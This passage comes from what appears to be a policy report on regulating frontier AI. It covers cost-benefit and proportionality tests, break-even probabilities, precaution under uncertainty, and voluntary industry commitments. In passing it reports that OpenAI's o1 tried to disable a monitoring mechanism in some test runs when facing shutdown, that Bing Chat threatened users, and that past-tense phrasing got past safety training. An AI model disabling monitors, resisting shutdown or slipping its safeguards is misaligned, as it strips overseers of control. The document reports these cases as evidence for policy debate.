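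A company can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges check whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice, without deciding whether they would have made the same one. This test also applies to deregulation. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the road safety agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency hadn't explained why it didn't require airbags alone. An agency that repealed a duty on AI developers would also have to explain why.

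The US Supreme Court has sometimes required regulators to consider costs. In the 2015 case Michigan v. EPA, the environmental agency had decided to regulate mercury and other pollutants from power plants without first considering cost. It later estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year, against $4 million to $6 million in quantifiable direct benefits, plus much larger benefits from reducing other pollution. The court held that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate.

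A 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, would pose more difficulty for a regulator of frontier AI. The Supreme Court rejected a stricter workplace limit because the agency hadn't shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. The lead opinion suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death might be significant and that 1 in a billion clearly wasn't. An AI regulator might be unable to say which figure was closer to the risk from a model. But the same opinion allowed the agency to rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. In a nuclear waste case three years later, the court said judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

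Neither check applies to the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, because state legislatures passed them and the federal rules bind only federal agencies. Courts generally defer more to legislatures than to agencies on economic questions, unless a law restricts a right such as free speech.

### A costly duty against a rare catastrophe

The traditions are easiest to compare on the same example. Suppose a security duty costs a developer $300 million a year and reduces the chance of a disaster that would kill 5,000 people and destroy $50 billion of property. If the regulator values each life at $10 million, the total loss from the disaster would be $100 billion. The table shows how the duty might fare if it lowered the yearly chance of the disaster by different amounts. All figures here and in the table are invented.

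| Fall in yearly chance | Expected benefit a year | Cost divided by benefit | US cost-benefit analysis | British gross disproportion | EU balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | 0.3 | Justified | Required | Balanced |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 3 | Not on these figures alone | Required | Probably upheld |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | 30 | Very hard to justify | Probably not required | Open to challenge |

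The traditions differ most in the middle row. An American agency would have to justify spending $300 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm, perhaps by citing benefits it couldn't price. In Britain, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 3 is well within the factor of 10 for high risks to the public. The duty also couldn't lower the yearly chance by 1 in 1,000 unless the chance was already at least that high. That is five times HSE's limit for an accident with 50 deaths, so cost would hardly matter if the British limits applied.

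In the EU, much would depend on who imposed the duty. If it was imposed by legislation, the developer would have to show that the duty was manifestly inappropriate, and a ratio of 3 probably isn't enough to show that. The developer might do better to argue at the second step that a cheaper precaution would work just as well.

The estimated benefit falls by a factor of 100 from the top row to the bottom. Estimates are least reliable for rare disasters, as HSE notes, so two competent experts could easily choose different rows. In this example, that disagreement matters more than the choice of legal test. HSE's usual remedy is a sensitivity analysis, in which the company changes its assumptions to check whether the conclusion still holds, but here it would not.

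### The value judgment in "balanced"

Even perfect estimates would not settle the third step. In the earlier table, evaluation D failed because five extra points of information didn't seem worth another €4.9 million. No experiment can determine how much those points are worth. One official may worry mainly about ransomware in hospitals and another about European start-ups losing ground to American rivals. They could agree on every fact about D and still disagree about whether to require it. If the official who prefers the cheaper test calls the expensive one "disproportionate", others may mistake a political preference for a technical finding.

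In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that the idea of risk is normative, because whoever defines a risk also decides whose interests count, and that marginalised groups tend to lose out. Fry adds that some AI technologies create deep uncertainties, where nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact of harm.

The objection is right about where the value judgments are, but that is no reason to stop balancing. A regulator that refused to weigh costs against benefits would still have to decide how much testing was enough. Regulators can, however, make that judgment visible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, made a similar point about an early draft of the Act, which required companies to reduce the risks of high-risk AI systems "as far as possible". They considered that standard unworkable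 if read narrowly and preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis and made the values involved more explicit.

British nuclear regulation shows the use and limits of a published standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), an independent review, found that regulators often made costly decisions out of proportion to the risk. It recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk the country should tolerate. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) agreed that caution had gone too far. It objected to a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation dose that a nuclear site gives members of the public, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. It said the target led to expensive upgrades with no health benefits. But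 the government kept the standard scientific model, under which even a small dose carries some risk, so the upgrades' health benefit should be tiny rather than zero.

The British government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry and to complete any changes by the end of 2026. It also asked an expert panel to clarify the terms for tolerable risk by June. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. If Britain still hasn't settled these terms after decades of regulating reactors, the AI Office is unlikely to settle them quickly for a much newer technology.

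Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right balance takes a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". They say researchers still have to work out how much information makes an evaluation suitable, when two evaluations are equally effective, and how to make good evaluations cheaper or less intrusive. For now, the AI Office could use their method to reject a useless or needlessly expensive test, but not to prove that two months of testing is right and six weeks is too little.

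## Deciding how much to do when the probability of harm is unknown

To weigh a rule's cost against its benefit, a regulator needs to know how likely the harm is, and nobody knows that for most risks from frontier AI. The standard terms for this problem, "risk" and "uncertainty", come from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished them in 1921. Risk means that people know the odds, as they do in European roulette, where the ball lands on a given number once in 37 spins on average, or in car insurance, where an insurer can count last year's crashes. Uncertainty means that people can describe what might happen but have no reliable odds for it.

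There is more evidence about the probability of some AI harms than others. Criminals already use AI for fraud, though Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how often. No model has permanently escaped human control, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often that might happen. Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that experts drew very different conclusions from the same partial evidence on AI-enabled attacks and loss of control. Some thought such harms were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

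### The break-even probability

A government can make some progress without knowing the probability, by working out how high it would have to be for a rule to pay for itself. Let C be the yearly cost of the rule, r the share of the risk it removes, H the harm done by one disaster, and p the chance of that disaster in a given year. In an average year the rule prevents harm worth r × p × H. It breaks even when this equals its cost:

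r × p × H = C, so p = C / (rH)

If a rule costs $200 million a year and removes 20% of the risk of a $100 billion disaster, its break-even probability is $200 million divided by $20 billion, or 1% a year. (These figures, like those in the worked examples below, are invented.) That is one disaster a century on average, or about a 10% chance of at least one in a decade. An official who thinks the true figure is between 2% and 5% can support the rule without deciding where in that range it lies.

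If the disaster would cost only $1 billion, the amount of property damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk, the break-even probability is 100%, meaning the same rule would pay for itself only if such a disaster happened every year.

| Harm from one disaster | Rule removes 5% of the risk | Removes 20% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 400% | 100% | 40% |
| $10 billion | 40% | 10% | 4% |
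| $100 billion | 4% | 1% | 0.4% |
| $1 trillion | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The rule costs $200 million in every cell, but the break-even probability varies by a factor of 10,000. A break-even probability of 400% means the rule would be worth its cost only if four such disasters happened every year.

People who disagree about frontier rules often disagree about H, the size of the harm. If a life is valued at $10 million, a cyberattack that kills 50 people is a $500 million harm, and an engineered pandemic that kills a million people is a $10 trillion harm. For someone who has the pandemic in mind, the 20% rule breaks even at an annual probability of 0.01%.

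The share of risk removed is just as hard to estimate. If the covered developers account for 40% of the risk and the rule makes their models half as dangerous, r is 20%. But if most of the danger comes from foreign open-weight models and the covered developers account for only 10%, r falls to 5%, and the break-even probability for a $100 billion disaster rises from 1% to 4%. There is little evidence for choosing between such estimates. Several developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well these work over time.

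A weak rule can still be worth adopting if it is cheap. A disclosure duty that cost $5 million a year and removed only 2% of the risk of a $100 billion disaster would break even if the disaster had a 0.25% chance of happening each year, a quarter of the break-even probability for the $200 million rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate them (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). If they are right, comparing the true probability with 1% isn't meaningful either. But a government that rejects the rule as too expensive for the protection it gives is still acting as though the probability were below 1%. The calculation at least lets other people see that assumption and challenge it.

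### Harm that nobody can undo

The break-even formula treats a dollar of harm the same whether or not anyone can repair the damage. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that this is a mistake when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is. Sunstein argues that they should then pay for an "option" to prevent the harm later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price without having to buy it. The paper is mainly about the environment, and one example is greenhouse gases, some of which stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

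Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case in AI. Suppose a model would bring users $1 billion in benefits, but there is a 2% chance that it has a dangerous ability that would cause $20 billion in damage. Three months of testing would show whether it has the ability and would cost $50 million, including the cost of the delay. The developer could instead sell access to the model immediately and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, which would limit the net loss to $1 billion.

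| Choice | Model is safe (98%) | Model is dangerous (2%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | Gain of $1 billion | Loss of $19 billion | Gain of $600 million |
| Test, and publish only if safe | Gain of $950 million | Loss of $50 million | Gain of $930 million |
| Sell access now, withdraw if dangerous | Gain of $1 billion | Loss of $1 billion | Gain of $960 million |

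Publishing the model now would bring an average gain of $600 million, but waiting is better by $330 million because publication can't be undone. If the developer can still withdraw the model after release, waiting is slightly worse than releasing it now. A regulator that followed this reasoning would require testing before an open release and be less strict about a release that the developer can reverse.

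The value of waiting depends on learning something in the meantime, so a three-month pause without testing only costs money. If the test missed half of all dangerous models, the average result of testing would fall to about $740 million, which is still better than publishing at once. If testing and delay cost more than $380 million, even a perfect test wouldn't be worth it.

The argument for keeping options open can also support delaying a rule. Companies spend money on hiring staff and redesigning their work to comply, and they can't recover it if the legislature later repeals the rule. Some of the harm from delaying a model is also irreversible, such as the death of a patient who needed a drug the model could have helped develop. The argument therefore favours measures that the government can easily withdraw, and it gives less support to burdensome ones, even when the harm they address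 is permanent.

### Rare disasters that dominate the average

The break-even formula is based on a single disaster of a fixed size, but real harms vary in size, and the largest can account for nearly all of the average loss even if they are extremely unlikely.

| Size of harm | Chance in a year | Average loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 1% | $100 million |
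| $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |

The average loss is $1.11 billion a year, and the largest and rarest disaster accounts for 90% of it. A $200 million rule that cut each risk by a fifth would save $222 million, slightly more than it cost. If the chance of the largest disaster were 1 in 100,000, the rule would save only $42 million.

No one can tell from experience which figure is right, because a century without the $10 trillion disaster would be about 99% likely at the higher chance and 99.9% likely at the lower one. Years of safe operation provide almost no evidence about the last row of the table, though they are good evidence about the first.

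Large losses also affect how a government should combine expert opinions. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster at 0.01%, 0.5% and 5%. The middle estimate is below the 1% at which the original rule breaks even, so a regulator using it would reject the rule. But the average is 1.8%, which would lead the regulator to adopt it. Taking the average makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be right, but it gives the expert with the highest estimate a great deal of influence.

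This reasoning can justify almost anything if taken too far. If someone values the loss of human civilisation at $1 quadrillion, the $200 million rule breaks even at a one-in-a-million chance of that loss, and nobody can show that the true chance is lower. An opponent can claim an equally large benefit from avoiding delay, such as the cures a superintelligent AI would find, and nobody can disprove that either. A government needs a minimum standard of evidence for taking a scenario seriously, so that its decisions don't depend on who names the largest number.

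### The precautionary principle

The best-known legal answer to uncertainty is the precautionary principle. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) cites the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment as a mild version of it. Under the declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

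The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets a minimum standard of evidence for using the principle. The science must be insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain, and a preliminary scientific evaluation must give reasonable grounds for concern that the effects could be more dangerous than the EU's chosen level of protection allows. Officials can then stop a product's distribution or order it off the market, according to *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex.

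The European Commission added conditions on what officials may do:

- The measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection.
- It must not discriminate, and it must be consistent with similar measures already taken.
- Officials must examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.
- They must review the measure as new scientific data arrive.
- They may make someone, such as the producer, responsible for supplying the missing evidence.

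The Commission wanted these conditions to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism.

The communication covers the environment and human, animal and plant health, but Mougan and colleagues describe the principle as binding on EU administration and apply it to AI testing. Cyberattacks would easily meet the Commission's standard of evidence, since models have taken over simulated networks and broken into real ones. Given the incidents of 2026, loss of control probably meets it too, at least for models that act outside their instructions. A scenario with no evidence for any of its steps, such as a chatbot secretly taking over the world's governments, would not meet the standard.

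Two of the precautionary principle's conditions are difficult to apply to AI. The "chosen level of protection" is a political decision, so officials can't use the principle to decide how safe is safe enough. A precautionary measure is also supposed to last only while the science is incomplete and the risk is too high for society to accept. For a pesticide, scientists may finish the missing study in a few years. But AI developers release new models every few months, so the science may never be complete, and a provisional rule could easily become permanent.

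### Sunstein's objection and the narrower principle

Sunstein (2003) sums up a stronger version of the principle as "better safe than sorry", which calls for caution until someone has established that an activity is safe. But regulation creates risks of its own, so a principle that requires regulators to avoid every possible danger rules out every option, including forbidding the activity, permitting it and doing nothing.

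Applied to a frontier model that finds software flaws, "better safe than sorry" rules out both releasing the model and delaying it. Criminals may use the model to attack hospitals if the developer releases it, but if a regulator delays it, hospitals go without a tool that could have found the same flaws before the criminals did. People who think the principle gives a clear answer are usually considering only one of these dangers.

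The objection is much weaker against the Commission's version, which requires officials to consider the costs of both acting and not acting. Sunstein also finds the milder versions sensible, but they give much less guidance. They allow a government to act without proof and then leave it to compare costs and benefits, which is hard to do when the probability of harm is unknown.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) later proposed a narrower rule, that governments should take extra care to guard against the worst outcomes of activities that could end in catastrophe. He gives three reasons for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss adds to the expected loss. Politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie far in the future. And the rule takes account of the difference between risk and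 uncertainty.

A frontier AI developer that has to delay a launch knows exactly what the delay costs and can complain to legislators immediately, but the people whom the delay saves from a disaster never learn that it saved them. This makes politicians likely to do too little, but only when the precaution is visible and the danger is not. After a widely reported disaster, they may well do too much.

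When the odds are unknown, a regulator can also compare the worst result of each option and choose the least bad, an approach called maximin. If the worst result of a testing rule is $200 million a year in wasted work and the worst result of having no rule is a pandemic, the regulator adopts the rule. Maximin requires no probabilities, but because only the worst case counts, the regulator would adopt the same rule even if the chance of a pandemic were one in a billion.

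Sunstein's narrower principle of guarding against catastrophe also avoids paralysis only if the possible catastrophes are mostly on one side of the decision. It supports publishing a safety framework fairly easily, because doing so has no plausible catastrophic downside. But supporters of a long national pause fear a disaster caused by AI, while opponents fear that a hostile state will get the most powerful AI first. Both fears are of catastrophes, so the principle doesn't settle the dispute.

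### The evidence dilemma

AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to those risks.

Part of the delay comes from the research itself. The laboratory trial of novices described earlier used models from mid-2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Quick tests often fail to predict what happens in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored similarly on standard tests to more reliable models. Other researchers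 got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Outsiders also can't easily check what a developer tells them. Companies often keep their training data secret, sometimes for good commercial reasons, and use models internally that are more capable than those they sell. The cost of training a leading model has grown by about 3.5 times a year since 2020, so a university can't repeat the work to check the results.

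Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence. If the public learns only what companies choose to publish, a government may know little more after three years than it did at the start. By then, companies will also have built products on the models it was considering regulating.

### Modelling and history as evidence

In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should not rely only on evidence of harms that have already happened. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. The report also counts theory, simulations and comparisons with past technologies as evidence, on the grounds that the science of testing AI is too immature to provide the randomised trials that doctors use.

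The internet is their example of an early mistake that became expensive to fix. Researchers were already warning about weak security in 1976, when the network served a small group of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was meant to count the machines online. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of those machines within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but did not fix the underlying weaknesses, which were still there when the network became commercial.

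The tobacco and energy industries offer a different lesson, because companies in both knew more than they admitted. Research in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own studies confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. A one-line warning appeared on American cigarette packs in 1966. Energy companies studied the climate from the 1960s to the 1980s, and ExxonMobil's scientists modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

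Climate policy also shows how a government can use a model to choose a response. The Stern Review, commissioned by the British government, estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of world GDP a year, while failing to act would cost 5% and possibly as much as 20%. If the spending prevented the whole loss, it would break even at a 20% chance of the smaller loss or a 5% chance of the larger one.

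AI researchers have no equivalent of the climate model. Physicists could calculate roughly how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes and check the answer against thermometer readings. AI researchers can test how a model behaves under pressure. In one 2024 test, OpenAI's o1 tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 5% of runs when the scenario indicated that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. That is useful evidence that models can behave this way, but nobody knows how to convert the 5% into a yearly chance of disaster. Such tests can therefore help a regulator decide which dangers to look for, but are much less useful for deciding whether a $200 million rule is worth its cost.

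The historical cases are also unrepresentative, because in all three of the report's main examples the warnings turned out to be right and the government did too little. A fair sample would include warnings that proved wrong and precautions that cost more than they were worth, such as the radiation target that the British government now considers excessive. Bommasani and colleagues do describe successful regulation of pesticides, buildings and cars, but they include no rule that a legislature came to regret. Their cases support the claim that early warnings can be worth acting on, but can't show how often they are.

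Bommasani and colleagues also recommend focusing on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This can greatly change the break-even result. If the yearly chance of a certain attack is 0.8% without AI and 1% with it, a rule on AI models can affect only the extra 0.2 percentage points. An official who compared the full 1% with the break-even probability would overstate the case for the rule by a factor of five.

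### Demanding proof first

People who want governments to wait have often used the phrase "evidence-based policy." Governor Newsom used similar language when he vetoed SB 1047. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote in an open letter to him about the bill that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks.

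Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of proof can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report that would have helped other researchers understand it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they discover, since the documents could be used against them in court. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A long run of success can be misleading too, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

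They also compare the AI debate to earlier campaigns over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries called for more research to postpone regulation. They present three anonymous quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third is from the Lofgren letter.

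The exercise shows that a demand for evidence can be a way to delay action, but not that it is one in this case. Honest and dishonest sceptics use the same words, and sometimes the sceptics are right. The tobacco companies demanded evidence while hiding evidence they already had, whereas much of the evidence about AI catastrophes doesn't exist yet, so a developer that says it is missing may be telling the truth.

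Casper and colleagues' best argument rests on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to start requiring companies to measure, record and report. They list 15 process measures, including registering frontier models, assessing risks and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that Britain and the United States each had only one of the 15 fully in place, a government AI institute.

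The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani was also the first author of a 2024 article that asked for strong evidence before "highly committal policy", which Casper and colleagues criticised as vague. The later California report favours disclosure and outside testing, and recommends a system for reporting harmful events, all of which would also produce evidence. Others have asked for a legal "safe harbour" for researchers who test models in good faith, because many developers' terms of service forbid the attacks on safeguards that such testing requires. In May 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting this.

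### What better information is worth

A reporting rule is valuable mostly because it improves decisions. Suppose a government is considering the $200 million rule and thinks the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3%. The rule would prevent $40 million of harm a year in the first case and $600 million in the second. If the government adopts the rule without knowing more, the average net benefit is $120 million a year.

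Suppose that a $10 million reporting duty would show which figure was right. The government would then adopt the rule only in the second case, for an average net benefit of $200 million, or $190 million after paying for the reports. The reporting duty prevents no disasters by itself, but it stops the government from wasting money half the time. Real reports would be slower and less conclusive, so the benefit would be smaller. There would be no benefit if nobody in government read them or was willing to change course.

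Agreeing on a response in advance is one way to make sure that evidence leads to action. People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will appear may still agree on what to do if it does. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows this idea from the banking rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, which require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, not the products they release. The required safeguards would automatically become stronger as such a model became more powerful, autonomous and widely connected. A test result above a level declared in advance could trigger tighter controls at once.

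The proposal would still depend on rough estimates. Mehta measures how much damage a model could do by multiplying its training compute by scores for its autonomy and reach, and this measure does not account for how likely the damage is. But under the proposal, legislators would not have to guess today how dangerous the models of 2028 will be.

### The case against acting early

Critics of early rules can accept that AI could cause a disaster and still argue that a government acting on guesses will probably guess wrong, and that its mistakes will last.

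The California report's history of the internet also gives a reason to be careful about regulating early. If early technical choices are hard to reverse, early laws are too. Training compute, which legislators chose as a threshold in 2023, has since become a less reliable measure. A rule aimed at the wrong danger also takes safety staff away from the right one. Suppose a rule costs companies $200 million and is meant to prevent a $100 billion disaster. If it removes only 1% of the risk instead of 20%, the probability of disaster at which it breaks even rises from 1% to 20%.

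Fixed compliance costs can also protect the largest developers from competition. A $10 million cost is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. Bommasani and colleagues warn against burdensome requirements that unfairly favour established companies. If smaller rivals give up, more products will depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one of them will affect more people. Revenue thresholds like California's help, but not for a start-up that grows past the threshold just as it becomes a serious competitor.

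The largest cost of a rule may be the public benefits lost when it delays a model, which don't appear in a company's accounts. Suppose the $200 million rule also delays by a month a model that would have brought the public benefits worth $12 billion a year. The delay costs another $1 billion, so the break-even probability for a $100 billion disaster rises from 1% to 6%. Some of the delayed benefits could be safety improvements, such as repairs to hospital software. Officials may find it easier to ignore this cost than the cost of an attack, because a cure that arrives a month late doesn't lead to a public inquiry.

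Some of the people making this argument have an obvious interest in it. *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI, which his company sells. But societies do make such bargains, and few people would ban cars to prevent every road death.

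Cars also show the limits of the argument. Accepting some harm from a useful technology is a good reason not to ban it, but does little to justify refusing a cheap precaution. The United States has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, and its road safety agency estimates that they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. The belts did not make cars unaffordable or stop them from carrying people.

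The critics' arguments are therefore strongest against rules that delay models or require expensive work on one predicted danger, and much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which delays nothing and doesn't require anyone to predict which danger will matter. Critics reply that reporting duties are the first step towards heavier rules. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but point out that it would be because the reports had persuaded legislators to act. That is a fair answer if legislators are equally willing to relax the rules when the reports are reassuring. An expiry date would make this more likely, because legislators would then have to justify keeping a rule rather than repealing it.

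## When voluntary commitments are judged insufficient

A government that wants to know more about frontier models can require companies to report, or it can ask them and trust the answers. In the first years after ChatGPT most governments asked. In February 2024 Britain's Conservative government set out what would persuade it to legislate instead. The UK government expected every country to need binding rules in the end, but feared that rules made too early would miss the real danger, go out of date or stifle innovation. It would consider a law only if it concluded that:

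- existing mitigations were no longer adequate;
- it had identified a targeted intervention that would reduce the risk;
- it could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risk;
- binding rules would significantly reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

Legislating only when both voluntary commitments and existing powers fall short is much like the necessity step in the EU's proportionality test, since a voluntary commitment restricts a company less than a law does. But the government attached no figures or deadlines to its five conditions. Ministers decide for themselves whether the evidence is good enough, and doubt about any one condition gives them a reason to wait.

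### How far companies kept their promises

President Biden's White House secured the first major set of voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023. Seven companies signed in July, and 16 had signed a year later. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average was lowest for the commitment to protect model weights, at 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

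These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in detail, because the description could help thieves. But a government that relies on voluntary commitments can't tell that company from one with poor security unless it can inspect them.

The promises made around the Bletchley Park summit had a mixed record. Before the summit, the British technology secretary asked seven companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. Leading developers also pledged to give the new AI Safety Institute priority access to their models, but this took longer. In April 2024, Politico reported that most had still not let the institute test models before release. By the end of the year, the institute had tested new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

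At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later, and METR counted 12 of the 20 with a published framework in 2025. Google had published one, but sixty British parliamentarians still accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document only weeks later. Google denied the accusation.

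A company can also lower its standards without breaking its promise, because it wrote the framework and can rewrite it. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. The clause is understandable given the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, but it means the least careful developer can weaken the others' promises.

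Voluntary measures have achieved more than their critics sometimes suggest, since companies published documents and opened models to testers without any law requiring it. But Britain's condition was confidence in *all* the relevant companies, and an average of 52% doesn't support that. DeepSeek, whose R1 was among the leading models of early 2025, never signed the Seoul commitments.

### The White House Accord

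President Trump's administration has tried to make voluntary promises easier to check. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, commits six companies to stronger internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.)

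The accord gained deadlines in December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Commitments with dates are an improvement on the promises of 2023 because they are easier to check. Anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas the promise to research society's problems set no date by which a company had to have done enough. Oddly, though, the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the one for a common minimum standard. During that month, auditors will have to use the company's own framework or plan work they can't yet start.

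The more serious weakness is that a company may not have to fix the problems an audit finds. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a company lets hundreds of employees copy its model weights. The company has kept its promise to have an auditor, and unless the January standards limit access to weights, it may have broken no other promise. Even if the standards do limit access, the accord is voluntary. The company could face action under US consumer protection law if it lied publicly about its audit, but it would be at less legal risk if it admitted the problem and did nothing.

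The accord also covers fewer developers than the 2023 commitments that preceded it. Microsoft and Amazon signed those commitments but are not among the six developers the accord covers.

### Japan and China

Japan put voluntary cooperation into a statute. Its AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, directs companies to make an effort to use AI responsibly and to cooperate with government policy. Officials can gather information, investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance. The act does not provide for fines or allow officials to take a model off the market. For stronger measures, Japan relies on existing laws, such as its criminal code and data protection law.

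Official guidance can be quite effective with a company that expects to deal with the same ministry for decades, but it is less certain to work on a San Francisco developer with a sales office in Tokyo. Japanese officials do, however, have a legal basis for asking questions, which Britain's AI Security Institute lacks.

China's binding rules are mostly about content. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The service must not produce material the state prohibits, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test for such material by writing at least 2,000 questions, and the model has to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. It must also refuse at least 95% of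 the questions it ought to refuse. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

For biological weapons and loss of control, China has relied mainly on softer measures. In December 2024, 17 companies made pledges through an industry alliance. A national safety framework, updated in September 2025, discusses both dangers, but companies cannot be fined for ignoring it. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI risk assessment only in general terms.

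China's government has ample power over its companies, yet it has also chosen voluntary measures for frontier risks. Its compulsory tests for forbidden content show that requiring tests before release is workable, since Chinese developers pass them and have stayed within months of the best American models. They are weak evidence of what a frontier law would cost, because asking a model 2,000 questions about forbidden content costs much less than running a realistic attack on a copy of a bank's network.

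### Britain's missing bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It repeated the commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, found that no bill to introduce these rules had appeared by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given the government the power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but the government hadn't used it.

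Pressure to legislate grew after the incidents of summer 2026. In September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, examined problems such as uncertain liability and the difficulty of tracing a harm to its cause. The rejected applicant Ms Smith faced much the same problems. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain.

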